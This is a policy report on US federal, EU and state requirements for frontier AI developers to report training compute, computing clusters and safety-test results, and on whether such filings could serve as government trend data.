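# Mandatory reporting by frontier AI developers as a source of government data on AI trends

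## What are developers required to report, and what makes a report useful as trend data?

Mandatory reporting legally requires frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, to give a government or the public information about those models and sometimes about the computers used to build them. The United States introduced such a requirement on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from model developers and owners of large computing clusters. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois enacted their own laws in 2025 and 2026.

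Lawmakers wrote these reporting requirements mainly for defense and public safety. But if every frontier developer has to report, officials might also use the filings to track the growth of AI, much as they track employment through employers' monthly reports. How well this works depends on what developers have to report and whether the requirements last long enough to allow year-to-year comparisons.

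### Operations, training runs and clusters

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model handles its data well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The laws measure that arithmetic by counting operations. An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Floating-point is the format computers usually use for numbers that are not whole, but the 2023 order counts both floating-point and whole-number operations (Federal Register, 2023). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

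FLOP measures the total amount of computation done, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine does it. Policy papers mix the two up. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), spells out FLOPs as operations "per second" while discussing legal limits that apply to the total.

The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten; 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the growth of AI, estimates the total for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, which is 25 times as many in a little over two years. Researchers outside the companies worked out both figures from public evidence.

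The amount of compute a developer reports depends on how it counts operations. Much of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The Commerce Department's proposal for a permanent reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), specifies that this step counts as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report roughly half the compute for the same work.

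Reporting rules also need to define where a training run begins and ends. The Commerce proposal covers "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes pre-training, the long first phase on a broad body of data, and later fine-tuning, such as learning from people's ratings of the model's answers. California adds together the operations used in the original run and in all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. In California the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the state's threshold of 10^26. The Commerce proposal applies the same threshold to a "training run",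 so it is less clear whether the developer has made one run above the threshold or two below it.

A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by fast networking so that they can train one model together. The 2023 order applied to clusters inside a single data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. If the estimates are right, training GPT-4 would take it a little over two days and Grok 4 about eight weeks. Real training takes longer, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long.

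### Why governments want the figures

The fullest official explanation comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the 2024 proposal. BIS collected the data under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the national defense. It argued that military suppliers would come to depend on "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general models that could pose serious security risks. To decide whether to stimulate development, BIS said, the government needed to know how many US companies were building such models, how many planned to, and how many owned the hardware to do it. BIS also wanted test results, partly to learn whether the models were reliable enough for defense work and partly to prepare for adversaries using them.

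BIS already surveyed other industries about employment, supply chains, production and research spending, so counting AI developers extended an existing program to a new subject.

New York's legislators had a different purpose: they wanted standardized disclosure and early warning of dangerous incidents. In the findings that open the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), they write that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that disclosure across developers is too uneven to protect the public. None of the ten findings mentions the pace of growth or the amount of computing in use.

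Without reports, governments depend on the same evidence as everyone else. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although its restricted release in April 2026 worried the White House enough that it considered government review of new models. Outsiders cannot tell from the list whether Mythos was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations or whether there was too little evidence to estimate the number.

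Plans are even harder for outsiders to see. Researchers can sometimes estimate the size of a finished model, but they have little evidence about a training run that a company has only planned. The Commerce proposal would have required companies to report activities planned for the following six months, so a notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15. Of the information these schemes cover, plans are probably the hardest to replace with outside estimates.

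### The six main duties

President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce proposal was based on that order and never became final. A November 2024 copy of its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

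California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois SB 315 takes effect on the same date, but its requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

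Each duty has a reporting threshold, the amount of compute, revenue or cluster capacity above which it applies. In the three states, a company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer, and must report more, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Status on October 7, 2026 | Reporting threshold | Who receives the data | Compute, clusters or capabilities? |
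|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Ended January 20, 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data); clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Commerce Department, in confidence | Compute: training activities, no total named. Clusters: location and computing power. Capabilities: safety-test results |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Never final | Training runs above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | BIS, in confidence, every quarter | Compute: current and planned runs, no total named. Clusters: yes. Capabilities: safety-test results |
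| EU AI Act | In force | Basic duties from 10^23 operations; fullest duties from 10^25, or if the AI Office designates the model | AI Office of the European Commission | Compute: notice that a model has passed the upper line. Clusters: no. Capabilities: model evaluations |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The public; California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Compute: no. Clusters: no. Capabilities: summaries of risk assessments |
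| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Same as California | The public; the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | Same as California, plus audit reports |

As the last column shows, only the two federal schemes covered clusters, and neither is in effect, which makes growth harder to measure. The state laws use compute to decide which companies must report, but do not require those companies to disclose their total compute. New York requires every frontier developer to publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with ways to contact the company. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. California's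 list is identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's new office can require further reports, so the list could grow.

At the federal level, companies now cooperate voluntarily. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

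### Stocks, flows and confidential filings

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, and a flow is an amount that arrives or leaves over a period. A country's compute stock is all the AI computing capacity installed there, or owned by its companies, on a given date. Training runs are a flow because they use some of that capacity each month. A government could see the number of large runs per month double while the compute stock hardly changed, if companies moved machines from serving customers to training.

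The 2023 order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, and required them to report the total computing power of each one, which amounts to a stock. The Commerce proposal applied to companies acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster, so its quarterly notices would mostly have recorded additions. Analysts can calculate a stock from additions if they also have an opening figure and a record of what leaves. The mandatory survey that BIS sent to developers on January 26, 2024 could have supplied the opening figure. The proposal required companies that had answered the survey to report any additions, updates or changes since then, and clusters that a company had sold or shut down would presumably have counted as changes.

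Who may see a report matters as much as what it contains. Some reports go confidentially to an authority, while others are public. Information reported under the Defense Production Act is confidential unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The states require both kinds of report. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report on its website. It may use its system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, as this report, and it may redact trade secrets if it explains the redaction. Large developers also send the authorities regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California's summaries go to OES (De, *California Enacts SB 53*). New York exempts these filings from its public-records law.

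Statistical offices usually protect confidentiality by collecting private returns and publishing only the total. This is difficult with very few companies. If a total covers two firms, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. New York and Illinois plan annual reports that combine and anonymize their filings, starting in 2028 and 2029, but the combined data will concern safety incidents.

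### What a source needs before it can support a trend

Reports can all be accurate and still be useless for measuring change. Analysts can treat them as a time series only if the source meets six conditions.

1. Analysts must know whom it covers. A monthly jobs survey works because the statisticians hold a list of employers and know which ones answered. Without the list, a fall in reported jobs might only mean that fewer firms replied. Illinois will publish the names of the large developers that file its required disclosure statement, which at least gives analysts a roll to check against.

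2. The definition has to stay put. Suppose the jobs survey counts people as employed if they work ten hours a week, and the next year counts anyone who works one hour. Employment jumps although nobody has hired anyone. Less than a year after the 2023 order, the Commerce proposal raised the network speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center.

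3. Reports should come at regular intervals. People who step on the bathroom scale only after a good week end up with a flattering record of their weight. The Commerce proposal fixed four reporting dates a year. A company that had reported once would have had to write in for the next seven quarters even with nothing new to declare, so that an empty quarter would appear as a zero and not as a gap. State transparency reports arrive when a developer releases a model, which means the company chooses the date.

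4. Somebody has to check the figures. A household may read its own electricity meter, but the utility sends an inspector now and then. Under the proposal BIS could return an incomplete answer and require a new one within 14 days, which tests whether a form is full and not whether it is true. The Defense Production Act does allow inspection of company books and sworn testimony. In Illinois outside auditors will examine whether large developers meet the law's safety-framework requirements, a different matter from checking an operation count.

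5. Analysts need access to the numbers. A school can keep each pupil's marks private and publish the average. If it locks away the average too, parents have no means of telling whether the school is improving. Commerce staff might have drawn a trend from the federal reports, but an economist at a university could neither use it nor find the mistakes in it.

6. The source has to live for several years. A gardener who keeps a rain gauge for one summer learns whether July was wet, and nothing about the climate. The 2023 order lasted under fifteen months, and its end came less than a year after BIS sent out the first survey. California's law, the oldest of the three state laws, has been in force for nine months.

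## What did the US government collect under the 2023 executive order?

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS is not known to have collected any other company data under the order. The survey answers are confidential, and no totals from them appear to be public. Outsiders can judge the survey only from the text of the order, the law behind it and a handful of official statements.

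### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the order, which the Federal Register published on November 1, 2023. They applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
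- who owned and held each model's weights, and how the company guarded them (anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer)
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws or dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

The order assumed that companies would test their models according to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had until July 26, 2024 to write it. Until the guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Since the survey went out before the guidance existed, BIS could collect results only from tests that companies had chosen to run. A company that had never tested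 for self-replication had nothing to report about it, and two companies that had tested for it could have used different methods. The results would be a poor starting point for measuring how capabilities change because they have no common scale.

Cluster owners had a shorter list. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The computing power of large clusters was the only amount of computing that section 4.2 required anyone to report. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists "the amount of computing power being used" among the things companies had to report, but for models the order used compute only to decide which ones it covered. A developer could have described a planned run above 10^26 operations without saying whether it would take 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26. BIS may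 have asked for the figure in its questionnaire, but nothing public shows that it did.

The order required the Commerce Department to set permanent thresholds, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until it set them, the interim thresholds applied, including one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA or protein sequences). These models are far smaller than the models behind chatbots, so probably none of them would have reached the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

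Biological models also fit awkwardly into the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires training on "broad data" and at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). A model trained on protein sequences may meet neither requirement. In the September 2024 Commerce proposal, BIS wrote that a separate survey would cover biological models. This suggests that BIS had not yet surveyed their developers four months before the order ended.

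Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to write a rule that would have required American cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model. This part rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. According to the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), Commerce had proposed a draft by January 29, but a draft rule does not oblige anyone to report.

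### How a Defense Production Act survey works

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act for the reports from developers and cluster owners. That section allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary to administer the Act, and it expressly covers industry studies. An earlier executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

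The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long experience with such studies. In a letter accompanying an earlier survey, it reported more than 60 industrial surveys and assessments since 1986. According to BIS, another section 705 survey covered older-generation chips made by Chinese companies and how much American telecommunications, car and medical device manufacturers relied on them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the same procedure for every industry, choosing the companies and sending each one a letter and a questionnaire. Under the survey regulations BIS has posted, a company must answer completely and on time, even if it has a nondisclosure agreement with a customer. Sending only totals when BIS asks for specific figures counts as noncompliance. If a company does not reply, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful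 refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

BIS may exempt some companies, including those that have been in business for less than a year. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a new, well-funded company could plan a very large training run in its first year. A survey that left out such companies would undercount the newest entrants.

Section 705(d) makes the answers confidential, and under the regulations the Under Secretary for Industry and Security decides on any national-defense exception. Someone who willfully discloses an answer faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

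In the letter for the earlier survey, BIS promised to publish answers only in aggregate and told companies that even their participation was exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). If the AI developers received the same assurance, BIS could publish a total but not the companies' names.

### The survey of January 26, 2024

BIS gave its fullest account of the survey eight months later, in the Commerce proposal. It had sent the questionnaire to companies it identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, and had collected information that answered the requirements of section 4.2(a). The questions therefore probably followed the order's list, but the questionnaire does not appear to be public.

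On the day the survey went out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed it at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University. According to a tracker of the order's implementation kept by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, she said the survey required companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to hand over their safety data. Three days later, the White House said in a fact sheet that agencies had forced the companies building the strongest AI models to hand over "vital information", above all the results of their safety tests, and that these companies also had to report large computing clusters.

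By September, the Bureau of Industry and Security was calling the January exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The release contains no results from the survey.

The pilot fell well short of the continuing duty, triggered by every new model, that Raimondo had described. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that nobody has to report under the survey regulations until BIS issues a survey, so the regulations could not create that duty on their own. Unless the questionnaire demanded updates, a company that began planning a large training run in March 2024 would not have had to report it to BIS until the next survey. The Commerce proposal would have required companies to report changes since January,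 which also suggests that BIS was not already receiving those updates.

It is also unclear how fully the survey covered computing clusters. The order applied to anyone with a large enough cluster, but BIS named only model developers as recipients of the survey. A company that owned a very large cluster and rented it to others, without developing models, may never have received one. The Stanford researchers noted that Raimondo did not explicitly mention clusters in her January remarks. But BIS described its permanent rule as a requirement for both AI developers and cloud providers.

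The White House counted both reporting duties as implemented. The Stanford researchers marked them "in progress", partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to comply. They had found no further conclusive evidence by the end of May 2024. In Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development*, an article on the September proposal, a law firm wrote only that the White House statement "now appears" to have referred to the survey.

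BIS has not said how many companies received the survey, who they were or how many answered. Sometimes the only available number is its estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, but that describes the industry in September 2024 and is not a count of recipients. No audit of the survey by the Commerce Department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office appears to be public.

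Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group opposed to the reporting duties, tried to get documents through FOIA. According to its *Complaint* (2024), the group sent requests to Commerce and NIST in November 2023 and sued both on January 10, 2024. One search listed in Commerce's acknowledgement pairs artificial intelligence with "Defense Production Act" and "4555", the US Code number for the Act's section 705. The group filed its requests more than two months before BIS issued the survey, so they could have turned up planning documents but hardly the companies' answers, which the Act would have protected anyway.

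### Did the Act allow it?

Republicans in Congress objected to the legal basis before the survey went out. At a December 2023 hearing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning. She pointed out that he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In a July 2024 letter to Raimondo, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Congress had "never expressly enacted" the requirements. He also worried about who would see the data, since some officials carrying out the order had previously worked for leading AI companies.

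Raimondo defended the survey at a House budget hearing in June 2024. Representative Jay Obernolte said the Act was meant for wartime munitions and AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. She replied that AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones had joined tanks and missiles, according to the partial transcript in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024).

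Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made a fuller case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025). She accepts that section 705 is broad. But the president may use it only to enforce or administer the Act, which she reads as meant to keep critical goods available for national defense. Presidents used the Act to expand mineral production in the 1950s, build the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. She argues that AI was not in short supply and that Biden justified the reports with vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias.

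Mehra also thinks the order might have failed under the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless the law is clear. However, she gives no figure for the cost of compliance, and a questionnaire sent to a few very large companies would be a weak case for applying the doctrine.

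BIS defended the reporting as an ordinary study of an industry that military suppliers would come to depend on. Its proposal cited the AI that manufacturers already used in aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software. Congress had also expanded the Act's definition of national defense well beyond munitions, adding critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

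BIS has the stronger argument on the basic survey. Mehra's historical examples are mostly orders, purchases and funding, but section 705 is a power to gather information, and BIS had been using it for surveys since the 1980s. BIS did not need a shortage before it could run a survey, since its survey of Chinese-made chips was about dependence on a foreign supplier. The reporting provisions of section 4.2 refer to the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense. They do not include the statements of purpose that Mehra quotes, about fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI content.

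Mehra's objection is stronger against the red-team results. Tests of whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a biological weapon mainly provide information about public safety, whereas a count of companies able to build advanced models is clearly information about industrial capacity. BIS connected the tests to industrial capacity by arguing that the defense industry must prepare for adversaries who use such models, which is a less direct link. Mehra accepts that a president could require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. So the disagreement is mainly about which reports the government may demand from AI developers, and for what reason.

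Mehra published her brief in January 2025, and President Trump rescinded the order the same month, before any court had settled the matter. A data series collected under section 705 would also have been at risk because Congress has to renew the Act periodically. Congress let it lapse in September 1990, for example. Kendler (2024), then the Commerce official in charge of export administration, told senators in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the authority for industrial studies would expire unless Congress renewed it before September 30, 2025.

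### What one round of answers can show

Calculating a rate of growth takes at least two measurements made in the same way, and BIS is known to have made only one. If six companies had told BIS in January 2024 that they were planning training runs above 10^26 operations, that would have been useful to know, but it would not have shown whether the number was rising, because it might have been two or ten the year before.

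If the questionnaire asked when each cluster began operating, BIS could have partly solved this problem by estimating the companies' capacity in 2022 or 2023. The estimate would have left out clusters that had closed or been sold before the survey, so it would have understated past capacity and overstated growth.

Companies probably reported little about finished models. BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that its threshold exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about a fifth of that threshold. Most of what companies reported about training in January 2024 would therefore have concerned future runs.

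Plans are weaker evidence than completed runs because companies postpone, shrink or drop them. BIS's general page on its surveys describes any forecasts that companies provide as "speculative" and intended for aggregate statistics. But plans can be checked later. Epoch AI lists three models above 10^26 operations, all released after the order ended: Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Grok 4 that July. If BIS still has the survey answers, its staff could check whether xAI and OpenAI had reported those projects in advance, and how many other planned runs never produced a model. That would help them judge how much to trust future plans.

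BIS could also survey the same companies again with the same questions while section 705 of the Defense Production Act remains in force, because its power to send surveys comes from that act and not from the 2023 order. It would have to add the developers that have appeared since the first survey and count them separately, so that surveying more companies did not look like growth.

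## What would the 2024 Commerce rule have added, and why was it abandoned?

The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024 would have required AI developers to write to BIS every quarter without waiting for a questionnaire. It would have added this requirement to the survey regulations as a new section, 702.7. Without the rule, BIS would have had to decide on each new survey separately.

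Thea Kendler of the Commerce Department described the plan as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release.

### Who had to file, and when

The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centers could be covered as well as businesses. The list left out subsidiaries that American companies incorporated abroad, so their training runs might have gone unreported.

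A covered person had to file if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired or developed a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. It also had to file if it planned to do either within six months. The procedure had five steps:

1. By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, the company emailed BIS a notice of these "applicable activities".
2. BIS sent back questions, and the company had 30 days to answer all of them.
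3. If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it, and BIS could keep returning it.
4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company had seven days to reply, although it could ask for an extension.
5. After a quarter with activities to report, the company had to keep writing for seven more quarters, even if only to affirm that it had none.

Suppose the rule had been in force by January 2025 and covered an invented developer called Fernhill.

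| Filing date | Fernhill's situation | What it sends to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | It expects a new cluster in May and plans to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in June | Notice of the cluster and the June run |
| April 15, 2025 | Both plans stand, and it has scheduled a run of 3 × 10^26 operations for September | Notice of the cluster, the June run and the September run |
| July 15, 2025 | The cluster is working and the June run is under way | Notice of the cluster and both runs |
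| October 15, 2025 | The June run ended in August, and Fernhill has canceled the September run | Notice of the finished June run |
| January 15, 2026 | It has no activity above the thresholds and plans none before mid-July | The first of seven affirmations, which continue until July 15, 2027 |

BIS would also have followed each notice with questions. If BIS's questions about the January notice reached Fernhill on February 3, its answers would be due on March 5. If BIS returned the answers as incomplete on March 12, Fernhill would have until March 26 to fix them. If BIS asked for clarification on March 30, Fernhill would have to reply by April 6, nine days before the next notice.

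BIS left unclear whether the October filing would have had to cover past activities. In the introduction to the proposal, BIS wrote that companies would report activities from the past quarter as well as plans for the next six months. But the paragraph of section 702.7 on the content of notices mentions only planned activities. On a literal reading of that paragraph, Fernhill could have written in October that it had nothing to report, and BIS might never have received confirmation that the June run had finished. Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden told clients in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* that companies would have to report both past and planned activities. A final rule would have needed to settle this, because a count of completed runs depends on it.

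Section 702.7 also did not require a company to explain a canceled plan. The September run would have been missing from the October notice, and BIS would have had to ask whether Fernhill had canceled it, postponed it or shrunk it below the threshold.

### Why plans are hard to get

Outside estimates and state transparency reports give officials little warning of training runs that have not started. Companies announce some projects in advance, but they choose which ones, and they have reasons to talk up their ambitions to investors or hide them from rivals. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive".

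The January 2024 survey had asked companies about plans, but only once. Under the proposed rule, most plans would have appeared in two notices in a row, as Fernhill's September run does in April and July. BIS staff could then have compared plans with results. For example, if companies had finished 15 of the 20 runs they announced over two years, BIS might have expected about six of the next eight announced runs to happen. Staff could also have measured the usual delay between planned and actual dates. This would have given officials a better basis than press releases for estimating how many large models would be in training by the end of the year.

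This forecast would have had a short range. A company that decided in January to start a training run in December would not have had to report it until July. The limit would have mattered less for clusters, because developing a cluster was also reportable, so one under construction would presumably have counted even if it was more than six months from opening.

A company would also have had some freedom to decide when an idea became a plan, because Section 702.7 does not define "plan". One developer might have reported a run as soon as its engineers proposed it, while another waited until the board approved the budget. The first developer would then seem to cancel more runs, even if the two companies otherwise behaved in the same way. BIS could have reduced this problem by tying the reporting duty to an event, such as approving a budget or reserving machines.

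### What the questions left out

BIS's questions had to cover the same topics that the 2023 order listed for models, from training plans to red-team results. BIS repeated the order's separate requirement for cluster owners in the rule's introduction, but left the location and capacity of clusters off the list of topics.

Egan and colleagues wrote that companies would have to report the location of their activities, but section 702.7 does not include that requirement. BIS could still have asked about location, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Without further questions, BIS would have learned from a notice only that a company was acquiring a cluster above the threshold. A cluster of 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second and one five times as large would each have counted as one cluster. BIS could have tracked the number of new large clusters but not the computing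 power they added, which it would need to estimate the stock of compute.

### BIS's estimates

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. That range is wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. BIS may have kept the estimate vague to protect the survey answers, or it may not have used them.

In the proposal for its own data collection, BIS relied on a public, independent estimate to support its claim that virtually no model in use passed the threshold. A footnote cited Epoch AI's "Tracking Large-Scale AI Models", published in April 2024. Readers could check Epoch AI's work, and BIS could hardly have cited the companies' confidential answers.

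BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds over the next few years, but said the department would update the thresholds, which might limit the increase. A smaller increase would spare some companies paperwork but make the number of reporting companies a less reliable measure of the industry's growth. If BIS raised the thresholds whenever the list grew too long, the count could stay flat while the industry expanded.

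The estimated workload was 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees each working 2,000 hours a year.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, considered BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year far too low. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, it divided the total by 15 companies and got 333 hours each, or about 83 hours for each quarterly filing. It argued that companies would need many more hours because the questions were complex, but gave no estimate of its own. Fifteen was the top of BIS's range for the number of companies that would have to file. If only five had to file, each would have 1,000 hours.

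Neither figure shows how heavy the burden would have been, since nobody had seen the questionnaire. But even if the burden were ten times BIS's estimate, it would equal about 25 full-time jobs spread across some of the richest companies in the world. The stronger objections were about what BIS would ask and how it would protect the answers.

### What commenters wanted changed

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024, and asked for views on the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of the data, and the thresholds. Agencies normally respond to comments when they publish a final rule. BIS never published one, so its only official reasoning is what it gave in the proposal.

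CCIA asked for filings once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and for 60 days to answer questions. It argued that quarterly reports would burden companies without enough justification and leave BIS with a lot of material to review quickly. BIS had defended the quarterly schedule as a way to get timely information while giving companies regular dates to plan around.

A half-yearly schedule would have kept most of the value. Since each notice covered the next six months, two notices a year would still have covered every month once, although BIS would no longer have seen most plans twice. An annual schedule would have been much worse, because a company filing each January would have described its plans only for the first half of the year, unless BIS had also lengthened the period each notice covered.

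CCIA also found it unclear whether a company had to keep filing details about a model or cluster it had already reported. It suggested that the company should only have to confirm that the model or cluster was still in operation. That would have saved work and helped BIS distinguish existing clusters from new ones.

Two other groups thought quarterly reports were too slow. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted BIS to be able to request reports between filing dates if there was a sudden breakthrough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that companies have one week to report any unforeseen dual-use capability, noting that one could emerge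 within days.

CCIA's argument concerned routine reporting, while these groups wanted prompt warning of dangers. BIS could have accepted both ideas by collecting routine figures twice a year and requiring urgent reports whenever something alarming happened. For trend data, BIS would have needed to keep the urgent reports out of the regular count, since their number could rise because models had become more dangerous or because companies had tested them more.

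Under the proposal, only companies would have reported to BIS. IAPS wanted a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties. The Future of Life Institute asked for a confidential channel for employees, who are likely to see a dangerous capability first but may fear retaliation. It also worried that a company might deliberately mislead BIS or pick the most convenient interpretation of an ambiguous result.

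An employee who knew that a run had used more than 10^26 operations could have told BIS if the company failed to report it. Such tips would have been a useful check, because under its own procedure BIS tested only whether answers were complete. But BIS could not have used them to estimate how often companies got their figures wrong. Tips come irregularly, and a year without any could mean either that every report was accurate or that employees were afraid to come forward.

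The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to report the raw data from red-team tests, not only averages. It gave the example of 100 biology experts who test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model might improve their results by 10 percent on average, while ten of the experts improve by 20 percent and ten don't improve at all. The average hides the ten who got the most help, and they are the most worrying because the weapon could kill many people.

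The institute also asked for anonymized profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any conflicts of interest. Experts can often get a model to do more than amateurs can, so a company that hired better testers could report more dangerous capabilities for the same model. BIS could have used the profiles to account for this. The institute also recommended that BIS define standard categories of information, such as the testing method, the scenarios and any results the company had excluded. BIS could then have seen which results were comparable, even though the tests would still have differed.

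The institute also proposed that each company's first notice summarize all its applicable activities up to that date, because a single quarter meant little without context. Companies that had answered the survey had already given BIS some of this history, but BIS would have had no such record for a newer developer.

CCIA objected to sending such sensitive information by email. It asked BIS to specify its security measures, collect as little as possible and state in the rule that the reports were exempt from FOIA requests. BIS had already taken that position on FOIA in an earlier survey, so the last request was mainly to have the exemption written into the rule. CCIA's objection to email was stronger, because a list of planned training runs and unsolved security weaknesses would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

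IAPS suggested that BIS develop criteria for sharing safety-critical reports with other organizations, and perhaps become a clearing house that sorted the reports and passed them on. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules would have made this difficult.

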